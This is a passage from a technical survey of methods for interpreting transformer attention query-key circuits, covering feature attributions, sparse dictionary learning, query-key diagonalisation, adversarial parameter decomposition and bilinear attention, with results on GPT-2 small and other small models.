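Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries moved both groups' attention in the expected directions and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Some support came from the weights alone, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ skewed positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. (O'Desky's fixed count of positive and negative eigenvalues concerns the symmetric part of the matrix, so it doesn't undermine this.)

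#### What the attributions miss

Kamath and colleagues say that their method explains attention scores but not attention patterns. It gives the terms for every source token, including negative terms, but someone has to inspect them by hand to learn why the head didn't attend to a competing token. They also left out position, which should matter in a text with several titled names, where "Sally" ought to attend to the nearest title. Reconstruction error was also a practical obstacle. In the multiple-choice example, the attributions showed that the head attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid most of how the model had computed that feature.

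Each attribution concerns one pair of tokens in one text, so it is better for suggesting a rule than establishing one. Luger and colleagues used attributions this way on the head that avoids matching a country with its own cities. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature with a "Zambian" feature that an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, whereas replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. But the attributions for the same team's line-width head gave no sign that it responds only weakly to years after 1986.

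### Learning which pairs matter

Explaining a head in general would require the whole table of coefficients, not just the entries active on one prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes that table from the weights and applies softmax along each row. If a few key features receive most of the probability in a row, the paper classifies the row's feature as a "query specialist". This identifies features with strong preferences, but it makes all the features in the dictionary compete. On real text, attention applies softmax over tokens, each with many features at different strengths, and most features in the dictionary are absent.

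*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from a project in Lee Sharkey's stream of the 2023–24 MATS training programme, gives two reasons not to trust the largest coefficients. The coefficients don't reflect how strongly the features are usually active. A large coefficient may also belong to a pair of features that never occur together in the right order, since a model can safely store such features in overlapping directions. The project therefore used data to learn both the features and the pairs.

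The team trained two sparse dictionaries for a layer, one for queries and one for keys. Each reads the normalised residual stream and predicts the queries or keys of all the heads. Ordinary reconstruction would waste effort here, because much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores that softmax reduces to almost nothing. The team compared attention patterns instead. If $D(q,k)$ is the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the true pattern and the pattern computed from queries $q$ and keys $k$, the loss is, apart from the weight of each term,

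$$D(\hat q, \hat k) + D(q, \hat k) + D(\hat q, k) + \sum_i |z_i|^{1/2}.$$

Hats mark the dictionaries' predictions, and $z$ contains the activations of both dictionaries. The two middle terms pair predicted vectors with real ones. Without these terms, the dictionaries could rotate all their predicted queries and keys together and still produce the same scores. The last term encourages sparsity.

The next step is to multiply the two decoders together, head by head. This produces a feature map $M[i,j,h]$, the amount that query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ add to the score in head $h$ when both have an activation of one. The team then trained a mask on this map, with a sparsity penalty, to remove every entry that the attention patterns didn't need. Leaving out a bias term, the score becomes

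$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_{i,j} z^Q_i(t)\; \text{mask}[i,j,h]\, M[i,j,h]\; z^K_j(s).$$

If the activations were linear in the residual stream, this would be a Tucker decomposition of the stacked query-key tensor. The query and key encoders would be its factor matrices, and the masked feature map would be its core. The sparse core makes the result more specific than an ordinary Tucker decomposition, whose core can be rotated freely.

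#### Results in GPT-2 small

The team applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 2,400 features each, of which only 14 to 20 were active per token. Substituting the reconstructed attention patterns recovered almost all of the model's performance, although the team notes that removing attention patterns does less damage than removing other components.

The mask removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries in the map and left 25,000 to 51,000. Most of that reduction came from dead features:

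| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible entries among live features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

The last column counts the pairs of live features across all 12 heads. Excluding dead features removes about 98–99% of the map before the mask is applied. By the team's figures, the mask then removes 80–90% of what remains, which still leaves a very long list to read.

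The small number of live features could mean that attention uses only a fraction of what the residual stream stores. The number hardly changed with dictionary size or learning rate, which supports this. But the team used no method for reviving dead features and suspects that its training was far from optimal. Many of the surviving features were active on a large share of tokens, although features are usually assumed to be sparse. One of these made several heads attend to the first token, which is the usual way of switching a head off.

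As a check, the team looked at two heads in layer 10 that previous research on the indirect-object task had explained. Head 10.0 copies names and head 10.7 suppresses them. The same pair of features contributed most to the attention of both, so heads with opposite effects can share a query-key comparison and differ in what they do with the result. Other query features, such as those on titles, also drew head 10.0 to names, with different strengths. The team suggests that GPT-2 may have several name movers because they specialise in different reasons for attending to a name. These examples are encouraging, but the team found many other features and pairs "extremely opaque".

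### From feature pairs to rules

Friedman and colleagues connected the pairs to a head's output. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features for the residual stream. A rule for an output feature with encoder direction $u$ consists of an attention score and a value score. The attention score, $d_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_k$, is between a query feature and a key feature. The value score, $u^\top W_V\, d_k$, is how much attending to the key feature adds to the output feature.

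They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates the output feature when a key feature occurs earlier in the text and a query feature occurs now. One feature in the first layer is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".
- An absence rule turns the output feature off when a distracting key feature attracts the attention instead.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer becomes more active as "games" appears more often.

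Because each rule contains both scores, the list of rules would show the bug that promotes "keep … in bay". A key feature's value score is the same whichever query feature attends to it, so the unwanted combination would appear there with the intended ones.

There are about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues searched only some of them. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of those key features, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much a small change in the pair's attention score would affect the output feature on real text. Ranking by this effect found more of the positive examples with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives.

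Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy by using the skip-gram rules to predict whether an output feature was active. They report that around 100 rules describe most features well, though in later layers the lists are longer and less accurate. But the test is lenient. Half the examples were those where the feature was most active, and half were random texts where it was off. A rule that always predicted "active" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 67%. Random texts also seldom resemble the positive examples, so a rule that is much too broad can still do well, as they acknowledge.

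The prediction also does not account for softmax. A feature counts as active if any matching key occurs earlier, however many other tokens compete for attention. Distractors are common. In the first layer, over a quarter of features have one according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. The share increases in later layers, and the results section reports that a majority of features overall have one. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor. Adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text progressively weakened the feature.

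In the web-address feature described earlier, "twitter" has a higher attention score at "com" (0.097) than "://" does (0.079). But the value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so nearly all of the suppression comes from "twitter" taking attention away from other tokens.

The method assumes that the key feature that attracts attention is also the one whose content the head copies. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample, a feature that responds when the previous token is an adjective. For this feature, the head attends by position, but its output depends on meaning. The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds to particular tokens. In later layers, they refer to features that themselves need explaining.

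### Query-key diagonalisation

It is hard to understand a head from tens of thousands of pairs per layer, or from 100 rules for each feature. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn features that make the table diagonal, so that query feature $r$ interacts only with key feature $r$. They called this query-key diagonalisation.

In Anthropic's circuits updates of July 2025, Chris Olah describes the query-key matrix of induction heads as roughly diagonal when written in terms of features, because each feature X is paired with just one other feature, "the previous token was X".

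For a single head, the method works as follows.

1. One encoder reads the head's query at token $t$ and computes activations $f_r(t)$. Another reads the head's key at token $s$ and computes $g_r(s)$.
2. The reconstructed score is $\sum_r f_r(t)\,g_r(s)$. Each feature contributes a tokens-by-tokens matrix of rank one.
3. Softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern.
4. Training minimises the squared difference from the original pattern, plus penalties that favour sparsity. These include separate L1 penalties on $f$ and $g$, an L1 penalty on their products, and the penalty against dead features that the team also used for multitoken transcoders.

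In later experiments, Jermyn and colleagues trained on all the heads of a layer together. The features could read the queries and keys of several heads, and learned head weights determined how much each feature added to each head's score:

$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_r m[h,r]\; f_r(t)\; g_r(s).$$

They also tried a version without softmax, which predicts the attention pattern directly.

#### A nonlinear relative of CP

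If $f_r(t)$ and $g_r(s)$ were the linear functions $a_r^\top x_t$ and $b_r^\top x_s$, the last formula would be exactly the score from the CP decomposition of the stacked query-key tensor, with the head weights as loadings. Query-key diagonalisation therefore resembles CP, but its features are sparse and nonlinear. It also fits attention patterns on real text, so score errors that don't change the softmax output don't add to its loss.

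The nonlinearity matters because an induction head has to match far more words than it has dimensions. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions should give a score of 1 when two words match and 0 otherwise, for 1,000 words. The ideal table of scores is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, but the head's table has rank at most 64. For any matrix, the square of the trace is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the trace is 1,000, so the squared entries must add up to at least 1,000²/64 = 15,625. The diagonal contributes only 1,000, so the other 999,000 entries must have a typical (root-mean-square) size of at least 0.12.

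A linear decomposition has to reproduce this interference, but sparse encoders can set the mismatched features to zero and represent only the 1,000 intended matches. If the real scores are large enough for softmax to suppress the interference, the reconstructed attention pattern will hardly differ from the original.

Since $d_{\text{head}}$ linear terms always reproduce one head's score exactly, diagonalisation is worthwhile only if it works with an L0 well below $d_{\text{head}}$.

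#### What happened

Jermyn and colleagues couldn't reach that standard with rank-one features. They struggled to find any setup that reduced the normalised squared error to about 0.25 while keeping L0 much smaller than the head dimension. Even that target is modest, since an error of 0.25, on the usual definition, leaves a quarter of the variation in the attention pattern unexplained.

In almost every version tested, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention scores. Many of these were interpretable and more elaborate than plain copying, such as induction on surnames, on syllables that begin with C or K, or on words for directions. The other features contributed almost nothing, however many there were. With a single head, they were dead or very rarely active. With several heads and no constraint on the sign of the head weights, about half raised the scores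 and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

Increasing the number of features didn't reduce the error at a given L0, as it normally does for an autoencoder.

### Wrong form or poor training?

Jermyn and colleagues offer two explanations. It may be impossible to model attention patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of rank-one features, or something may have been wrong with their training. They suspect the first explanation is correct.

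The cancelling features are good evidence of a training problem. They add to the sparsity penalty without reducing the error, so removing them would lower the loss, and training missed even this easy improvement. The failure to find a much better set of rank-one features is therefore weaker evidence that none exists, although the cancelling features don't show that one does.

A diagonal table may be the wrong form because, although it suits induction unusually well, it may not suit other behaviour. Suppose a query feature should raise the scores of five key features by different amounts. A full table can represent this with one active query feature and five entries. If the key features stay separate, a diagonal table needs five copies of the query feature, all active together, which raises L0 from 1 to 5. Merging the five key features into one avoids this increase, but the merged feature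 may be less accurate and harder to interpret. If many features have several partners, we would expect roughly the observed result, in which induction worked and little else did.

Sign constraints may add to the difficulty. If activations can't be negative, a feature with a positive head weight can only raise a score. The "yellow" and "banana" pair lowers the scores of discordance heads. Without negative head weights, a diagonal model would have to get the same effect by raising the scores of all the competing tokens.

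Bilinear sparse dictionary learning provides some indirect evidence about whether one-to-one pairing is the problem. It reproduced the attention patterns of 12 heads in GPT-2 small with 14 to 20 active features on each side, well below a head's 64 dimensions, so sparsity at each token was not the obstacle there. The main difference from the other project is that each feature could have several partners. But the two projects also used different models and measures of success, so the one-to-one pairing may not have caused the trouble. Training full and diagonal tables on the same heads would settle this.

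Jermyn and colleagues responded with higher-rank features, whose encoders are matrices, so $f_r(t)$ and $g_r(s)$ are short vectors and each feature contributes their dot product to the score. A single feature could then match any of several words with its partner, as an induction head does, but a reader has to interpret a subspace instead of a direction. Without the nonlinearity, the method would be a block-term decomposition with one loading per head. Lee and colleagues used contrastive covariance to find subspaces of up to ten dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues kept rank-one pieces but let every query piece interact with every key piece.

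The same Anthropic team had reported no success with higher-rank features by May 2026. In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues write that nobody knows how to decompose an attention layer the way transcoders decompose an MLP layer. They list attention-output autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa as existing attempts, but not diagonalisation. Their doubts about rank-one units don't settle whether diagonalisation works. Like Lorsa's trouble with small query-key dimensions, those doubts concern units that each have their own softmax, whereas diagonalisation adds its features before the softmax.

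## Splitting attention weights into parts that span heads

The methods that learn query and key features all replace the layer's own queries and keys with the output of new encoders. Adversarial parameter decomposition, by Bushnaq and colleagues, keeps the layer's weights and uses text only to decide how to divide them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, chosen so that the model needs few of them on any one token. In an ordinary layer, one matrix produces the queries for all the heads and another produces all the keys, so a subcomponent can span several heads.

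### Two earlier versions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic requirements that the parts should add up to the model's weights, that the model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and that each part should be simple. In this first version, every part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. It estimated each part's importance from gradients and kept only the highest-ranked parts.

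*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. It also replaces the gradient estimates, which are often unreliable, with a learned prediction of which subcomponents the model can do without. The experiments in both papers used only toy models. Other researchers later used the second method to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task.

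### Deciding what an input needs

The 2026 version works as follows.

1. Write each weight matrix as $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the sum leaves out, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. Train a second network to predict, from the model's activations on a text, the causal importance $g_c(t)$ of every subcomponent at every token. This is a number between 0 (the model can do without it) and 1 (the model needs it).
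3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask, $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays. One with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and penalise the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. One loss term uses random values of $r_c$. Another uses values that an adversary has chosen, by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible.
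5. Penalise the importances themselves, so that few subcomponents count as necessary.

The model must therefore keep working when any combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removed, which is stricter than requiring that it work when all of them are removed. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other out on some text, removing only one changes the model's output, so the method has to count both as necessary even though removing both would change nothing.

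The weaker test would also accept a useless decomposition that has a separate component for every training text. Each component would reproduce the model's output on its own text, and all the others would be declared unnecessary for that text. This lookup table would reproduce every output without showing anything about how the model works. It fails the stricter test because switching some of the other components back on ruins the output.

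A further penalty breaks up subcomponents that perform two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed such subcomponents in some decompositions. For a subcomponent that the model needs on $n$ tokens, the penalty grows roughly as $n \log_2(1+n)$, slightly faster than $n$ itself. Replacing one subcomponent needed on 200 tokens with two needed on 100 tokens each therefore lowers the total penalty from about 1,530 to about 1,330.

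Nobody has explained how the network that predicts the importances works. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and it takes the whole text as input, including later tokens. Researchers can study what a subcomponent reads and writes without this network. But any claim that the model needs a subcomponent on a particular token relies on the network's prediction.

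### The query-key expansion

Let $u^{h}_{Q,c}$ be the part of a query subcomponent's write vector that belongs to head $h$. The read vector $v_{Q,c}$ has no head index, since every head reads the same residual stream. Leaving out the remainder, head $h$ has

$$W_Q^{h} = \sum_c u^{h}_{Q,c}\, v_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W_K^{h} = \sum_{c'} u^{h}_{K,c'}\, v_{K,c'}^\top.$$

Multiplying the two gives a double sum over query and key subcomponents:

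$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} G[h,c,c']\; v_{Q,c}\, v_{K,c'}^\top, \qquad G[h,c,c'] = u_{Q,c}^{h\top}\, u_{K,c'}^{h}.$$

The attention score is then

$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_{c,c'} G[h,c,c']\,(v_{Q,c}^\top x_t)(v_{K,c'}^\top x_s).$$

All the heads share the same list of comparisons, but each head has its own weights for them. With rotary encoding, the weight also depends on the distance between the tokens, $\Delta = t-s$ (not the remainder here), because the rotation $R(\Delta)$ goes between the two write vectors.

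### A Tucker decomposition chosen by use

If one puts the read vectors into the columns of two matrices, $V_Q$ and $V_K$, the stacked query-key tensor becomes

$$T[h,i,j] = \sum_{c,c'} G[h,c,c']\; V_Q[i,c]\; V_K[j,c'].$$

This is a Tucker decomposition in which $V_Q$ and $V_K$ are the factor matrices for queries and keys, $G$ is the core, and the head index is uncompressed (its factor matrix is the identity). Bushnaq and colleagues do not describe their method this way. Any way of writing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of rank-one terms produces the same form, so the form does not show whether the parts are meaningful.

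Matching the weights does not determine the directions of a Tucker decomposition. A higher-order SVD chooses perpendicular directions, whereas this decomposition chooses them based on which subcomponents the model needs on which tokens. Suppose the model uses one query subcomponent on verbs and another on digits. Replacing them with two mixtures would leave the weights unchanged, but the model would then need both mixtures on both kinds of token, and the penalty would rise.

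Training compares the model's final predictions, so the method can also mark terms that don't affect the softmax output as unnecessary without changing those predictions. The arbitrary coordinates inside each head, which were a problem for *TensorLLM*, also matter less. A change of coordinates alters the write vectors of queries and keys in opposite ways, so $G$ and the masked model's predictions stay the same. Only the penalty on the remainder depends directly on the coordinates.

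The method also has something in common with sparse dictionaries. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a follow-up that aims to make parameter decomposition scale, writes the output of a decomposed matrix as

$$\hat y_t = \sum_c g_c(t)\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c.$$

A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it uses a ReLU where this formula has a separately learned gate. This formula also requires the ungated terms to add up to the original weights, which a transcoder does not.

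That requirement limits how well the method can handle superposition. A transcoder can use one term per feature for the earlier head that copies three features at 120 degrees in a plane. A parameter decomposition can't, because the term for feature 1 would have to read a direction perpendicular to features 2 and 3, and no such direction exists in the plane. Two terms that are needed together would work better. More subcomponents than dimensions therefore help only if later steps, such as a softmax or a ReLU, suppress the interference between them. For plain copying, a few terms that work as a group may be a better description than one feature per word.

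In the experiment on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 512 subcomponents for each 768 × 768 query and key matrix, so these matrices couldn't have more subcomponents than dimensions. They allowed up to 1,024 for each value and output matrix.

### What the method found in one layer

The language model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions, and uses rotary encoding. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available across the model were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them on a typical token.

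Most of the attention analysis concerns layer 1, the second of the four. This layer has 15 live subcomponents for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for outputs. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents give the core 720 query-key pairs per head. If the live subcomponents account for the layer's attention, all six heads compute their queries from 15 directions out of 768, far fewer than the 128 that Klein and colleagues kept in their compact GPT-2 models.

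Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. One value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words that place events in time, such as "December" and "2002". A few respond more to position in the text, such as two query subcomponents that respond just after the first token.

Every query and key subcomponent has some weight in several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the computations are spread over heads, but it may be even weaker than that. Nothing in the training favours subcomponents confined to one head, so by default one would expect some weight in every head. The lengths of the write vectors also depend on each head's arbitrary coordinates. Pairs of subcomponents give better evidence, because the entries of $G$ don't depend on those coordinates.

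### Attention to the previous token

Head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. Query subcomponent 316 (Q316) and key subcomponent 329 (K329) seem to be responsible. The model needs Q316 on 96.7% of tokens and K329 on 99.8%. In head 1.1 and others, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

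A pair with almost no preference for particular tokens can still direct attention by position. With rotary encoding, if both activations were the same on every token, their term in the score would depend only on the distance between the tokens. In a layer without positional encoding, the term would be constant and would not affect the softmax output.

Removing Q316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference, but this comparison favours Q316 because the results were averaged over all tokens, and a subcomponent that matters on only a few tokens barely changes that average. A more specific test was to remove only the Q316–K329 pair's contribution to the attention scores. On the example prompts, this eliminated the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it.

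These interventions are more convincing than the plots of interaction strength. To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues rescaled each head's interaction strengths to have the same spread, reasoning that every head has its own softmax. But softmax depends on the scale of the scores. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 0 raises the first attention weight from 0.88 to 0.98. After rescaling, a head with only weak interactions can look as strongly involved as one with strong interactions.

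#### What the heads move

Several heads that attend to the previous token might all copy the same information or each copy something different. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' output-value matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. Their measure is 1 for identical matrices and 0 for subspaces that don't overlap. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 without the weighting. The random baseline with the weighting comes from simulations.

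The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, while the subspaces they write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads copy different information from the same token, which would let the layer copy more than the 128 dimensions one head can carry.

The evidence is indirect because the comparison covers everything a head copies, regardless of what made the head attend. Restricting the data to tokens where K329 matters doesn't help, because it matters for nearly every token. If the interpretation is right, these heads share query-key terms but not output-value terms, and a decomposition that gave both kinds of term the same head loadings would miss this.

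Luger and colleagues lacked an example of a computation spread over several heads, and the Q316–K329 pair is a good candidate. But Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that spread computations over their heads and perform more computations than they have heads. Three behaviours in a layer of six heads are too few to show that.

### Punctuation at different distances

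Q316 also interacts with K119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and to some common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs K119 on 16% of tokens. The pair directs head 1.4's attention to text boundaries many tokens back, and that of heads 1.0 and 1.5 to boundaries a few tokens back. In head 1.2, its effect is slight and limited to very recent boundaries. In head 1.1, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend to themselves.

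A CP term with one fixed loading per head couldn't describe this, because each head's weight for the pair changes differently with distance. Keeping the head index uncompressed and adding distance as a fourth index allows for these differences.

Boundaries are useful for closing brackets and quotations, and one prompt shows the pair in this role. Given `< u , v`, the model assigns probability 0.547 to a closing `>`. The explanation Bushnaq and colleagues extracted for this prediction includes Q316 at "v" and both K329 and K119 at the opening bracket. Removing layer 1's attention-output subcomponents at "v" reduced the probability to 0.015.

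The next layer's search is more specific. Two of its query subcomponents, which respond partly to what layer 1 wrote at "v", match key subcomponents for opening brackets and similar symbols. Removing this layer's attention-output subcomponents at "v" also cut the probability of `>`, to 0.02, but raised that of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not the correct kind. An account of induction would also require tracing this dependence between layers.

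### "It is" and "there is"

In the third, more selective behaviour, Q308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists". It pairs mainly with K218, which responds to "it", and K485, which responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". These pairs make the verb attend back to the word that introduced the phrase, mainly in head 1.3 and less strongly in head 1.5.

Q308 activates strongly on most linking verbs, including "is" in "she is", but it usually matters only if a word like "it" or "there" came before. This follows from the bilinear form, in which a strong query has little effect without a matching key.

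The detector is crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Both pairs respond to phrases such as "it is", though the pair with K218 does so more reliably. Four value subcomponents tend to matter alongside either key, and a fifth only alongside K485. The evidence for this behaviour is interaction strengths and example texts, with no ablation like the one for Q316.

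In these examples, Q316 and Q308 each have at least two important partners, so one-to-one pairing may have been the problem with query-key diagonalisation. With 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, one-to-one pairing would leave at least 33 of the keys unpaired. Bilinear sparse dictionary learning also found fewer live features for queries than for keys in all three layers it covered. The two methods have different starting points, but both suggest a full table of query-key pairs, in which queries have several partners each.

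### Subcomponents in constant use

Bushnaq and colleagues note that the vast majority of attention scores in layer 1 seem to involve at least one subcomponent that is nearly always active. The method identifies subcomponents by differences between tokens, so it has the least information about these. If the model needs two query subcomponents on every token, it also needs any two mixtures of them on every token. Replacing the subcomponents with the mixtures leaves the penalty unchanged, so the choice of directions is as arbitrary as in an ordinary matrix decomposition. Kruskal's theorem, which relies on differences between heads rather than tokens, has a similar exception for terms with proportional head loadings.

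A comment on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. Q316 may be an example. It takes part in two behaviours with different purposes, but the model depends on it at almost every position, so the penalties do little to split it.

Layer 1 may also be a poor example. It has 848 live subcomponents, including those in its MLP, while the other layers have between 1,943 and 3,709. Its MLP subcomponents interact with each other unusually often. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological", so the low count of 15 query subcomponents could be partly an error of the method.

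Decompositions run from different random starting points match only moderately. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.52 for read vectors and 0.48 for write vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices it was 0.28. These averages aren't specific to attention. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case the numbered subcomponents are one of several useful descriptions.

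The model is also small. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but results from a four-layer model are weak evidence for that.

### How much removal the model can survive

The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents but not the remainder, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero. The last figure matches the loss the model had reached after about 12% of its training, so the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents still contribute something.

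The predictions get much worse when an adversary chooses how to remove the unnecessary subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst way to remove them and measured the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are far worse than uniform guessing.

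This matters because the approach is supposed to let researchers combine explanations. If the model needs one set of subcomponents for one text and another set for a second, a model with both sets should handle both texts. That holds only if the extra subcomponents are harmless on texts where the method classifies them as unnecessary.

An explanation can seem excellent and still fail this test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 on their own. When an adversary controlled the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation trained to withstand the adversary needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. The six are enough to predict "her", but they leave out most of what stops the model from predicting something else.

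Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. A model with superposition contains many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. Suppose 100 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The total is typically around 0.1 in size, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones raises it to about 0.5. That increase wouldn't show that the decomposition had split the model in the wrong places. To discourage such attacks, the adversary must use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur.

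Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition is good enough if it withstands the removals someone would realistically make to understand or edit the model, on the texts that person cares about. They also suspect that much greater robustness is possible. The practical standard is reasonable, but the divergences above don't show whether the decomposition meets it, because the adversary's choices may be nothing like the edits anyone would make. A more direct check would be to combine the subcomponents the model needs on several texts and see whether the model still handles each text. They suggest steering a future adversary towards such combinations, but haven't reported results.

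## Replacing softmax so that the whole layer is multilinear

All the methods so far take trained transformers as they are, so softmax and the MLP nonlinearities limit what can be learned from the weights alone. The alternative is to train models that use only additions and multiplications. Such a model computes a polynomial, so its behaviour on every input can be analysed algebraically from its weights. Advocates call these models tensor transformers.

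### Bilinear MLPs

The proposal began with MLP layers. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested studying layers that multiply two linear functions of the input, instead of applying a nonlinearity such as ReLU to one:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = D\,\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Writing out one output gives

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k = \sum_{i,j} B[k,i,j]\;x_i x_j, \qquad B[k,i,j] = \sum_n D[k,n]\,L[n,i]\,R[n,j].$$

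The three matrices therefore already form a CP decomposition of the tensor $B$, with one term for each hidden neuron $n$. Sharkey wanted to extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues from attention-only models to models with MLP layers.

The formula resembles an attention score, except that both factors come from the same token. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, only the symmetric part of each slice $B[k,:,:]$ affects the output. Symmetric matrices have perpendicular eigenvectors, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used these to find out which inputs drive a chosen output. For an output direction $u$, they add up the slices with weights $u_k$, take the symmetric part $Q$, and compute its eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

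$$u^\top \text{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

Pearce and colleagues' main language example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One sparse autoencoder feature at the output of an MLP layer promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. It activates when a negation feature occurs together with a feature that promotes negative words, and neither is enough alone. Two eigenvalues of $Q$ stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. The activation computed from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, and 0.76 at large activations. They say they cherry-picked this circuit.

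A pair of opposite eigenvalues is what one would expect from a layer that multiplies two features:

$$(a^\top x)(b^\top x) = \tfrac14\big((a+b)^\top x\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big((a-b)^\top x\big)^2.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, the eigenvectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, at 45 degrees to both features. The eigenvectors therefore describe how the layer combines "negation" and "negative word". But neither eigenvector is one of those features, so finding the features required a sparse dictionary.

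In all but the shallowest models, the method also needs a dictionary to choose $u$, and the results depend on how well that dictionary is trained. In three models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, counting only tokens where the feature was active. But when Pearce and colleagues varied how long they trained autoencoders for one layer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 after the shortest run to 0.59 after a run 16 times as long, while the reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

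### Bilinear attention

Attention needs a bigger change. Bilinear attention gives each head two query-key matrices and multiplies their scores, with no softmax:

$$A_{ts} = \big(x_t^\top W^{(1)}_{QK}\,x_s\big)\,\big(x_t^\top W^{(2)}_{QK}\,x_s\big).$$

The head then moves information through its output-value matrix as usual. Written out in full, entry $i$ of one head's output at token $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t}\;\sum_{a,b,c,d,e} W^{(1)}_{QK}[a,b]\;W^{(2)}_{QK}[c,d]\;W_{OV}[i,e]\;\;x_t[a]\,x_t[c]\;x_s[b]\,x_s[d]\,x_s[e].$$

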